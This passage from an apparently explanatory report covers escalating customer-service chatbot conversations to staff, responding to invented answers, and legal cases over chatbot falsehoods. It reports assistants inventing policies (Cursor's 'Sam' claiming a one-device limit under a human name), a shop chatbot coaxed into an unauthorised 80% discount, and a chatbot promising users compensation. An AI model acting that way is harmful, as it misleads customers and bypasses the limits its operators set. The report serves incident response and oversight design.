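|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks | "Can I talk to someone?" | A button on every screen, and common phrases | Little, unless the company hides the button |
| The topic is on a list | A fallen power line | Fixed rules that run before the model answers | Dangers that nobody listed |
| The possible harm is high | A customer on home oxygen asks about a planned power cut | Account notes, the sum of money, actions that can't be undone | Facts the customer hasn't mentioned |
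| Sources conflict | Two pages give different cancellation fees | Whether the retrieved passages agree | A single outdated page |
| The assistant has failed twice | A customer rephrases the same question again | Repeated questions and abstentions | A wrong answer that the customer believes |

Any one of these should be enough to send the user to a person. The limit of two failures is a judgement, and a user who reports a fallen power line should be sent to a person immediately.

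A list of emergencies can take account of a patient's circumstances as well as their symptoms. At Noora Health, nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month over WhatsApp. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service first used a language model to judge whether each message was an emergency. To find out why the model had made a mistake, staff had to read its reasoning message by message, which wasn't feasible at that volume. In the new design, the model only picks out symptoms and the patient's circumstances, using a vocabulary that clinicians wrote. Fixed rules then determine what counts as an emergency.

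When this system fails, staff can see whether the model missed a symptom or the rules didn't cover it. The design might also have helped with the asthma case, because a rule could classify repeated inhaler use without full relief as an emergency regardless of reassuring details elsewhere in the message. The model would still have to identify the inhaler use, though, and patients don't always mention what matters.

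### What happens in a handover

Suppose the customer on home oxygen asks the electricity company's assistant what to do about tonight's planned power cut. The software stops the model from answering and opens a case. Once the case is open, it tells the customer that a person will take over and gives the team's name, the approximate wait and the case number. It also tells them to call the emergency services at once if their oxygen is failing. The company should write this message in advance and have the software fill in the details, because a model writing its own message could confirm a transfer that never took place.

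The staff member needs enough information to start without questioning the customer again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the original request word for word, what the system has already tried, why it escalated and on what evidence, the saved state of the task, and next steps clearly labelled as suggestions. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) adds the full chat history and a readable summary of what the system was trying to do. The summary saves time, but a model wrote it, so it could contain a confabulation. Staff should therefore also see the customer's exact words, the retrieved passages and the trigger that the software recorded.

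Someone has to own the case at all times. Until a staff member accepts it, the owner should be the shift supervisor, not a queue. If nobody accepts it within a set time, the software should alert the supervisor and offer the case to someone else. Whoever accepts the case keeps it until they close it or a named colleague takes over. Meanwhile, the assistant should stop answering on the subject, or the customer may get conflicting instructions from the software and the staff.

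Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a common format for recording these steps. In one of their ten illustrative journeys, "abstain and escalate", a system declines to decide and passes the task on. The protocol records this as a separate entry in a log that participants can add to but not rewrite. The log distinguishes deliberate abstention from silence, a timeout or a crash. In many current systems these look alike, so a supervisor can't tell whether the assistant recognised the danger or merely stopped working.

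In another of their examples, an agent proposes a refund above its limit. A reviewer changes the amount and records why, a second reviewer approves the larger sum, and an auditor can later replay the case. CHAP is a proposal at version 0.2, and its example journeys are not requirements. Shahid and colleagues consider it ready for experiments and early pilots, but advise deployers that need stability to wait for version 1.0. A deployer can copy the idea today by giving abstention, timeout and failure separate codes in its own records.

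When nobody is available, the software should tell the customer so. It can offer a call at a stated time, keep the case open and give the customer a way to add information. That is fine for a disputed bill but doesn't help with a problem with tonight's oxygen supply, so the company needs someone on call or an outside emergency number for every topic on the danger list. If it has neither, the assistant shouldn't invite such questions at night.

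### A legal right to reach a person

Spain has turned the first trigger in the table into a legal duty. Law 10/2025, published in the official gazette, BOE (2025), bans companies from using answering machines or similar systems as their only customer service. A chatbot must let the customer ask for a person at any moment, from the start of the conversation. That person must reply in real time, and the company must respond to 95% of such requests "on average" in under three minutes. (The wording mixes a percentage with an average, so it is unclear exactly how to calculate compliance.)

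The law covers basic services such as electricity, water, passenger transport and post, whatever the company's size. It covers other consumer businesses if they have at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million on the balance sheet. It also covers central government. Banks and telecoms companies follow the rules for their own sectors first.

Several other provisions affect handovers. Companies may not cut a customer off because the wait is long, and a customer who is unhappy with the first person can ask for a supervisor. Customer service must keep the same hours as the business. For continuous services such as electricity, customers must be able to report interruptions at any time. The company must also prove that it complied, so it needs records of when each customer asked for a person and when one answered.

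The law took effect on 28 December 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Publication of the Customer Service Act* (2025). Sources disagree about how long companies had to adapt. The law's preamble refers to six months, which would have ended in June 2026, while the certification company Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* gives a deadline of 28 December 2026. A company that isn't ready should check the transitional provision rather than rely on either summary. A deployer with customers in several countries has to check each country's law, because Spain's doesn't determine what customers can demand elsewhere.

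### How many people it takes

Suppose the electricity company's assistant handles 10,000 chats a day and escalates 12% of them. At 8 minutes each, those 1,200 conversations take 160 hours. If each member of staff has 6 productive hours in a shift, the company needs about 27 people. If the assistant escalates 20%, the 2,000 conversations take 267 hours and the company needs about 44 people.

Every extra percentage point therefore requires a little over two more people a day, so a cautious trigger needs testing before it goes live. If a good handover record saves staff two of the eight minutes, the work at 12% falls to 120 hours and the company needs 20 people instead of 27.

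These are daily totals. Having 27 people at work every day of the week requires about 38 on the payroll if each works five days, before allowing for holidays and illness. Demand also varies over the day. If 15% of the handovers arrive in the busiest hour, that hour brings 180 conversations and 24 hours of work. With exactly 24 people on duty, any run of long conversations would create a queue they couldn't clear.

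Call centres use a standard formula, Erlang C, to work out waiting times. If customers arrive at random and nobody gives up, 27 people would answer about 85% of those 180 customers within three minutes. Reaching 95% would take 29 people, all working in that same hour. If Spain's target means 95% within three minutes, a company that divided 160 hours by six and hired 27 people for staggered shifts would therefore miss it at the busiest time.

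A company that can't afford this has few good options. It can improve the pages that cause the most handovers, or offer call-backs to people whose problem can wait, as long as they can still speak to someone now if they choose. Making the button harder to find would also reduce handovers, but it would mostly leave people stuck with an assistant that had already failed them.

### Loosening human review in stages

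Escalation usually begins with a trigger, but a deployer can also have a person review every decision at first and relax the review later. Utah, for example, already lets one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Suppose a state went further and let an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments.

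A physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, physicians would review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they would check a weekly sample.

The stages make sense because physicians reviewing the first 100 decisions can catch errors before they reach anyone. By contrast, Cursor's support desk sent out an assistant's invented answer with no staff review. But if physicians found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 without an error it could be as high as 0.6%. Those rates may be tolerable for a short list of acne creams, but not for drugs where one wrong prescription could put somebody in hospital.

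Another deployer could use the same stages for refund or benefit questions, basing the length of each stage on how much harm an error could do. It would also need a rule that returns the assistant to full review after a serious error, a change of model or a widening of the range of questions, because the earlier cases are weak evidence of how the changed system will behave.

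## Cursor's support assistant and how to respond to an invented answer

Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. In April 2025, an AI assistant that answered its support emails invented a rule about how customers could use the product, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions. The company quickly corrected the answer in public but never fully explained it.

### How a login fault became a policy

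Creative Collaboration's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) reports that on Monday 14 April, a developer who worked on a desktop, a laptop and a remote machine found that logging in on one ended the session on the others. According to *An AI customer service chatbot made up* (2025), the developer emailed support and soon got a reply signed "Sam", which described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy and Sam was an AI agent, but the developer suspected neither.

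The developer had also posted about the logouts on Reddit, where other users took Sam's email as official confirmation of a new rule. The claim was easy to believe because it explained the logouts, which users could reproduce by switching machines. Many programmers use several machines every day, so the supposed rule gave them a good reason to leave. Fortune described "a wave of cancellations", but nobody has published a number.

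About three hours later, the company replied on Reddit that the policy didn't exist. By then moderators had locked the thread and removed the original post, which probably made the correction harder to find for people who had already read the claim.

### What the company repaired and what it left unexplained

Cursor co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and Hacker News. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces The Register's account of both posts. Truell wrote that customers were free to use Cursor on multiple machines and that the reply came from "a front-line AI support bot". The company was checking whether a recent change to how it secured login sessions had caused the logouts. It refunded the developer who raised the problem and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

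The company then fixed the problem. The logouts seem to have come from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. On slow connections, the fault created extra sessions.

That explains the logouts but not the email. Truell called the answer incorrect and attributed it to AI, without saying which model wrote it, what instructions it had, or whether it had searched any documents first. The company also hasn't said how many customers got the same answer, though The Register refers to "some folks" and the New York Times to "several customers". Truell's posts don't mention writing to the other customers, and Cursor didn't reply to Fortune.

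Cursor did well to correct the answer quickly and plainly, and it handled the problem better than New York did with its business chatbot. The label addresses a fair complaint, that customers thought they were writing to a person. But, like New York's disclaimers, it doesn't make later answers more accurate.

Cursor kept using AI for support. In December 2025, Nolan reported in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* that, according to Truell, an AI system was handling 80% of support tickets from the company's own employees. This use is safer than customer support because an employee who gets a strange answer can ask a colleague.

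### The first hour

Suppose another company sells video-editing software for $20 a month, and each subscription covers three computers. A customer complains that the company's assistant told them each subscription covered only one.

A company has to notice a complaint before it can respond. In Cursor's case, the developer reported the fault by email to the same assistant that then explained it away. A person might never have seen the email if the developer hadn't also posted in public. A deployer needs to give users at least one way to report a wrong answer without going through the assistant. It can also use software to count each day's questions by subject. A sudden rise in questions about logouts would have pointed to the login fault even if every reply had been correct.

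Next, someone grades the incident by how much harm the answer could do and how many people it has reached. The grade sets a deadline for stopping the false answer. The times below are only examples.

| Harm if somebody acts on the answer | One user | Several users | Spreading in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted time | One week | Two days | Same day |
| Lost money or a missed entitlement | Same day | Four hours | One hour |
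| Danger to health, or a loss nobody can undo | At once | At once | At once |

Cursor's incident belongs in the right-hand column of the middle row. The software company has only one complaint so far, but it should assume that other customers got the same answer and treat the case as "several users" until it finds evidence otherwise in the logs.

The company can then contain the error in one of four ways:

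- A fixed answer suits a question whose right answer is already known. The software shows "Your subscription covers three computers" to anyone who asks, without involving the model.
- Blocking the topic is better when nobody is sure of the right answer yet. Questions about it go to staff in the meantime.
- If the false answers began just after a change to the model, the instructions or the documents, the company can undo the change. This may bring back whatever errors the change had fixed.
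- Switching the assistant off is the last resort, for when staff can't tell how far the error extends or when any further mistake could be dangerous.

Within minutes, before it understood the login fault, Cursor could have begun replying with a fixed answer that there was no limit on devices, that some users were losing their sessions, and that engineers were investigating.

Staff should save the evidence before anyone changes the system, because they may never be able to reproduce the answer afterwards. They need the customer's exact question, the reply, the retrieved passages, the model version and the instructions in force at the time. A copy of the search index is also worth keeping, because staff will soon start correcting pages. If the company automatically deletes conversations after a set period, such as 30 days, it has to suspend deletion for the ones it needs.

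### Searching 40,000 conversations

The software company's assistant has handled 40,000 conversations in the past 40 days. Staff search them by keyword, using terms such as "laptop", "device" and "second computer", and by meaning, as retrieval does. Together, the searches find 600 conversations on the subject. Staff read all 600 in ten hours, at about a minute each, and find that the assistant gave the false one-computer limit in 90 of them.

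The assistant was wrong in 15% of the conversations on this subject, but these errors appeared in only 0.2% of all conversations. A random weekly check of 300 conversations would have missed them completely about half the time. When it did find one, the error would probably have looked like an isolated mistake.

Staff can't be sure that they have found every case. They could read a random 300 of the other 39,400 conversations, but even if none of those contained the claim, as many as 1% of the 39,400 still might, or nearly 400. The overlap between the two searches gives a better estimate. Suppose the word search found 75 of the 90 and the meaning search found 80, with 65 found by both. If the searches miss conversations independently, the estimated total is

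75 × 80 / 65 ≈ 92

so staff have probably missed about two. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It comes out too low if both searches tend to miss the same oddly worded replies, so a third search for phrases from the false answers themselves is sensible.

Staff should also check the date of the earliest of the 90. If it came on day 12, they should look at what changed around then. If it came on the first day of the period, they should search further back, because the error may be older than 40 days.

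Six customers asked twice, so the 90 conversations involve 84 people. Billing records indicate that nine of them cancelled soon after getting the answer and 12 bought a second subscription. The other 63 did neither. Some may have stopped using the product on a laptop, which billing records would not show.

### Whom to tell and what to tell them

The company should write to all 84 customers, not only the one who complained. If an employer pays for some of the subscriptions, the company should also write to the person who manages them, who may have bought extra ones because an employee told them about the false limit. It should tell support staff too, or they may repeat the false limit when customers quote it to them. It should send the saved record to the model's supplier. If the claim has spread in public, the company should post a correction wherever it spread and leave it there. Readers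 of the Reddit thread about Cursor may well have outnumbered the people who got Sam's email, and Cursor could not have identified those readers from its support logs.

A correction needs the false statement, the true one, the dates, what the company has already done and what the customer can do next. For example:

> Between 12 March and 9 April, our AI support assistant told some customers, including you, that a subscription covers one computer. That was wrong. A subscription covers three, and this has not changed. If you bought a second subscription because of our mistake, we have cancelled it and refunded every payment. If you cancelled, we can restore your account and give you a free month. If the answer caused you any other loss, you can reply to this email and a member of staff will deal with it.

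Refunding one payment to each of the 12 customers would cost $240, which is too little to justify asking them to prove why they bought a second subscription. It also isn't worth asking the nine who cancelled to prove why they did, even though a few of them would probably have left anyway.

Corrections are often vaguer than this, and New York's notice about its chatbot didn't mention wrong answers. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) is a better model, though it concerns a news article containing quotations that an AI tool made up, not an assistant's answers. The publication named the error, called it a serious failure and reported that a review of recent work had found no other cases. A deployer should also check for other invented answers, because an assistant that invents a limit on the number of computers may also have invented limits on storage or exports.

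Compensation is harder to settle when the false answer was a promise. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a small British business whose chatbot offered an 80% discount after a customer pushed for it, then produced a code. The customer placed a large order and paid a deposit. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was invalid. Returning the customer to where they started seems fair when they pushed the chatbot towards an absurd offer, but less fair when someone asked an ordinary question and spent money because of the answer. Air Canada lost a case of the second kind before a tribunal after refusing a passenger the refund its chatbot had described.

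### Finding the cause

Staff can use the saved record to tell four possible causes apart. They first look for the false claim in the retrieved passages. If it is there, the source page is wrong. If it isn't, they look for the true rule in those passages, and then on the company's other pages.

| Cause | What staff find | Repair | Regression test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | No page gives the limit on computers | Write the page, and have the assistant abstain until it is ready | Ask with the new page in the index, then with it removed |
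| Outdated page | A retrieved page about an old plan gives a limit of one | Correct or delete it, along with any copies | Ask again whenever a plan changes |
| Failed retrieval | The right page exists, but the search didn't return it | Add the words customers use, or change how software cuts and searches pages | Check the retrieved passages as well as the answer |
| Invention by the model | The right passage was there, and the reply contradicts it | A clearer instruction, a check of replies against passages, or another model | Ask the same question many times |

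Choosing the wrong fix can waste weeks. Instructing the assistant more strictly to follow the documents doesn't help if the page is outdated, and rewriting the page doesn't help if the search never returns it.

An invented answer that follows a missing document or a failed search involves two faults. The model lacked the information, and it answered anyway. Writing the missing page fixes only the first fault, so the assistant will probably invent something else when a customer asks about another subject that no page covers. The test for a missing document therefore includes a run without the page.

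When the true rule exists but wasn't retrieved, staff can add the right passage to the saved input and rerun the question several times. If the answer is correct every time, the problem was in the search. If the model still sometimes gives a limit of one, both the search and the model need work.

Cursor's error seems most likely to have come from a missing document, though this is a guess. Companies seldom write pages about rules they don't have, so there may have been no page saying that customers could use several machines. There was almost certainly no page about a login fault that the company hadn't yet diagnosed. A customer asked about the fault, no document explained it, and the model produced a plausible reason. The model could also have misread a page about session security. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the retrieved text, if there was any.

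### Testing the repair

Staff can use the 90 conversations as regression tests in the customers' own words. They should also include some of the 510 conversations in which the assistant didn't give the false limit, because a fix can break answers that used to be right.

One correct reply isn't enough to close the incident. If the fault appears at random in 15% of replies, it takes 19 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 300 runs without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate has fallen below 1%. Software can do these runs overnight. The company should remove the fixed answer only after they pass, and staff should read every reply on the subject for the first week or so.

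The review comes last, when nobody is in a hurry, and should establish how long each step took. At the software company, the assistant gave false answers for 28 days before anyone noticed, so earlier detection would have helped much more than faster containment. The review also needs to look outside the assistant. Cursor changed its login sessions, and its support assistant then had to answer questions about the effects. A rule requiring staff to give support a short explanation before releasing such a change might have prevented the email, or at least given the assistant accurate information to use.

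### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents doesn't cover most customer-service assistants. *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report these incidents to the national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists some of the high-risk fields, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An assistant that answers questions about video software falls outside all of these.

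The incident must also lead to one of the harms listed in the Act: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). An invented answer could well count as the malfunction behind such harm. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that the Commission's draft guidance lists significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples of malfunctions. But a lost $20 subscription isn't serious harm to property on any ordinary reading.

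It is less clear when the Article 73 reporting duty will take practical effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed many of the duties on high-risk systems when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the postponed provisions as those that define the legal framework for high-risk systems. If so, a reporting duty that depends on that framework probably has little practical effect until those provisions apply. A supplier of recruitment or benefits software should take legal advice before relying on that reading.

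Under Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), only the AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That would cover OpenAI's ChatGPT, but not a shop's assistant that runs on an OpenAI model.

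*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The rules for developers may have gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that one recent incident involving OpenAI was reportable but that future ones may not be.

For now, the AI Act doesn't seem to require an ordinary deployer to report an answer like Sam's to anyone. Other laws might, for example if the reply disclosed another customer's personal data or if the deployer is a bank with its own regulator.

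### What the state attorneys general asked for

The most detailed official US list of response steps comes from a letter that 42 state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) sent to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, on 9 December 2025. The letter is about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The letter defines a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including output in which software presents itself as human. Sam's email would count as delusional both because it stated a false rule and because it did so under a person's name.

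The letter asks the companies to:

- log incidents publicly, with the corrective measures they took
- publish a timeline for responding, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs
- publish statistics on complaints
- name the executives responsible
- recall a product if they can't stop dangerous outputs
- notify users directly and promptly if they were exposed to potentially harmful ones

The attorneys general asked for these commitments by 16 January 2026, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* confirms. American Bazaar notes that such letters have no legal force of their own. They do put a warning on record, which could count against a company later. The attorneys general also argue that existing state laws require companies to warn users of risks, avoid selling defective products and refrain from deceptive practices.

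Anysphere wasn't among the 13 companies, and the letter is mostly about suicide, delusions and the safety of children. Deployers still have some reason to read it. Law firm Fox Rothschild's note *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) warns that a company that uses a chatbot it didn't develop may also be liable for putting its output in front of consumers.

The definition is too broad for some of the requests. Read literally, it would require a public log to include every false output from a system with hundreds of millions of users, which nobody could compile. Direct notice is much more practical for a single deployer, which can search its own logs for one claim and write to 84 people. There is no public evidence that Cursor took this step.

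### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database lists the Cursor case as *Incident 1039*. The entry includes a short description, the organisations involved, the groups harmed and excerpts from three press reports. It classifies the case as unintentional misinformation after deployment.

Someone investigating a similar failure would find little else there. The entry leaves out the refund, the new labels, the race condition and the number of people affected, and it lists the model's developer as unknown. It dates the incident to 19 April, five days after the first logout reports and two days after the press covered them. It also names Cursor's login system as an implicated AI system, although its fault seems to have been an ordinary software bug. The three "similar incidents" it lists are a racist Microsoft chatbot, biased sentiment analysis and Uber cars running red lights.

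Most of these gaps come from relying on the press. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also relies on news sources, from which it collects cases automatically. Cursor's customers were programmers who post on Reddit and Hacker News, where technology reporters look for stories. If a housing association's assistant gave 90 tenants the same false deadline, the press might never report it, and the incident would then have no entry. The number of entries therefore can't show how often assistants confabulate or which kinds of deployer have the worst record.

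The databases are more useful as a source of test questions. After reading the Cursor entry, a deployer could ask its own assistant to explain a fault that none of the product's pages mention. The assistant should say it doesn't know and pass the question to someone who can find out.

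## Air Canada, Google and OpenAI in court

Cursor refunded the customer whose complaint exposed a rule its assistant had invented. In February 2024, a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger who had followed its chatbot's advice and been refused a refund. A German court has since held Google responsible for false AI summaries, while OpenAI and a Chinese company have won cases over answers that were also false. The outcomes depended on factors other than falsity, such as whether anybody had lost money and what the company could prove about its precautions.

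### A wrong answer with the right link

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

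The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the trip. A customer who opened the link would have found the correct rule.

Moffatt booked a flight to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a flight home for $845.38. (All sums in this case are in Canadian dollars.) They also phoned the airline, and an employee said the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that Moffatt and the employee discussed whether the fare could be claimed afterwards.

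Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. On 5 February 2023 they sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund. It later argued that it had offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they hadn't accepted.

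Moffatt claimed $880, and a year later the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02. The $68 the airline saved by refusing the claim wouldn't have covered much of an employee's time on the case.

Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a generative model. The airline didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer-service chatbots still used scripted replies. If this one did, a person wrote the false sentence or failed to update it, so it wasn't a confabulation as NIST defines the term. The case is still relevant to deployers of generative assistants because the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology.

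### The five elements

Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal ground for the claim. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to prove five things on the balance of probabilities.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed them a duty of care | It did, as a company providing a service to a consumer |
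| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot |
| It made the statement negligently | It hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't |
| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare |

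Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot".

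The airline also argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why the web page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

Finally, Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that sets out its fares and conditions, but didn't give the tribunal a copy of them. Rivers therefore found that the airline hadn't proved a contractual defence. The terms might have changed the result.

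The award was the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges: $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The decision contains two slips in addition. The tickets cost $1,640.36 in total, not $1,630.36, and the reduced outbound fare comes to $464.23, not $474.23. Together these cost Moffatt $20.)

Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put people where they would have been without the false statement, not where they would be if it were true. Both measures probably gave the same sum in Moffatt's case, because a correct answer would have let Moffatt ask for the discount before flying. The measures differ when an assistant invents an offer, as the British shop's chatbot did with its 80% discount. That customer could expect the deposit back but would have a much weaker claim to the discount.

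The same test would work against the furniture shop. If its assistant tells the customer who bought the sale lamp that they have 30 days to return it, and the shop rejects the return on day 20, the customer can show a duty of care, a misleading answer, reasonable reliance and a loss equal to the price of the lamp. Grounding the answer in a retrieved passage doesn't help the shop, since leaving out an exception can mislead. The shop's best defence would be to contest negligence, using evidence of the care it had taken.

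### Google's summaries about two publishers

False answers can also harm people who never used the assistant. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) ruled on a complaint by two related publishing companies about AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. In January, searches for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam" had produced summaries that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word.

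The summaries linked the publishers to businesses they had nothing to do with. According to the summaries, the publishers trapped customers in subscriptions, billed people after phone calls that never took place, and changed names to avoid identification. Both summaries cited a law firm's article, but it was about another business and didn't mention the publishers.

German courts have long held that a search engine operator usually has to act only when somebody alerts it to an obvious violation. They reason that the operator can't check every page it links to and that people need search engines to find information online. Google argued that this rule also covered its summaries.

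The court disagreed and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google's AI had reworded the material, organised it under its own headings and added advice to readers. Above all, the summaries contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also found that Google could compare a summary with its sources without contacting the page owners, and that people could use the internet without AI summaries. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, the publishers might have had no remedy, since they couldn't sue website owners for claims those owners had never made.

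The invented business connections were ungrounded, so checking the summaries against their sources could have caught them. But this check alone would not have protected Google, which cited negative customer reviews to support other accusations, such as failing to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. The court held that Google had adopted these accusations by restating them in its own words, and that reviews from unknown users didn't prove them true.

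The court banned most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It refused to ban two. One appeared in neither summary. The other was about working with a debt collector. The publishers hadn't disproved it, and the court didn't think it was damaging enough to require Google to prove it true.

### Why Google's links and later corrections didn't help

At the hearing, Google argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI text and can check it against the links. The court accepted that this might be so, but held that the possibility of disproving a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. German press law already applies this rule to headlines, so a newspaper is liable for a headline that makes a complete claim on its own, even if an article inside gives a fuller account. Google's summaries were likewise complete in themselves and contained no warning that they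 might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to investigate. The court added that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

Checking the links might not have worked anyway. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that AI Overviews were right 91% of the time but that the linked pages didn't support 56% of the correct answers. Google's link led to an irrelevant article and gave it no defence. Air Canada had no defence either, even though its link led to the right rule. Research on news answers suggests that few readers open such links.

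Google also handled the publishers' complaint badly. The publishers' lawyer sent Google a letter on 2 February and emailed a copy. Google replied that day that it couldn't process complaints at that address and referred the lawyer to an online form, which the lawyer then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check a summary begins only when somebody complains, because the publishers had complained twice.

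By the time of the ruling, the summaries had changed, and one included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. Google argued that these changes resolved the dispute. The court held that the risk of repetition remained, because Google hadn't signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and its software might generate the old claims again.

Google said it would appeal and described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims* (2026).

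German courts disagree about AI summaries. On 1 June 2026 a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over them. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Berlin and Munich rulings, the Berlin judges thought users understood the text as a summary of other people's websites and declined to treat it as the search company's own commercial communication. The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about how ordinary users read a summary, and a higher court may have to settle that. A Hamburg court took a view closer to Munich's. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, reports that the court held Grok's operator liable for the chatbot's false claim that an association received government funding.

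### OpenAI's win in Georgia

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. When Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. Riehl then gave it a link, and ChatGPT replied that it couldn't read documents online. After several more attempts, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the lawsuit, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

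Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim.

The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had a copy of the complaint, and knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. Riehl worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and never published it.

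The second was fault. Walters had to show that OpenAI had fallen short of what a reasonable publisher would do, but he offered no evidence of what that was. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce hallucinations as industry-leading, and Walters didn't challenge this. He argued instead that it was negligent to release a product known to make such mistakes. Cason rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to meet a harder test by showing that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false.

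Third, Walters admitted under questioning that the output had caused no harm. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can get punitive damages.

Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, warns against drawing broad conclusions from such a weak claim. If a stranger had believed the accusation and cancelled an advertising contract with Walters, the first and third grounds would have been much weaker. OpenAI might still have won on the second, unless Walters had found an expert of their own.

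### A chatbot that promised compensation

The Chinese case began in June 2025, when a user asked a chatbot about university admissions. The chatbot gave false information about a campus and repeated it when the user objected. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*, the chatbot then promised the user 100,000 yuan if its information turned out to be wrong. It also suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user did, for 9,999 yuan (about $1,440).

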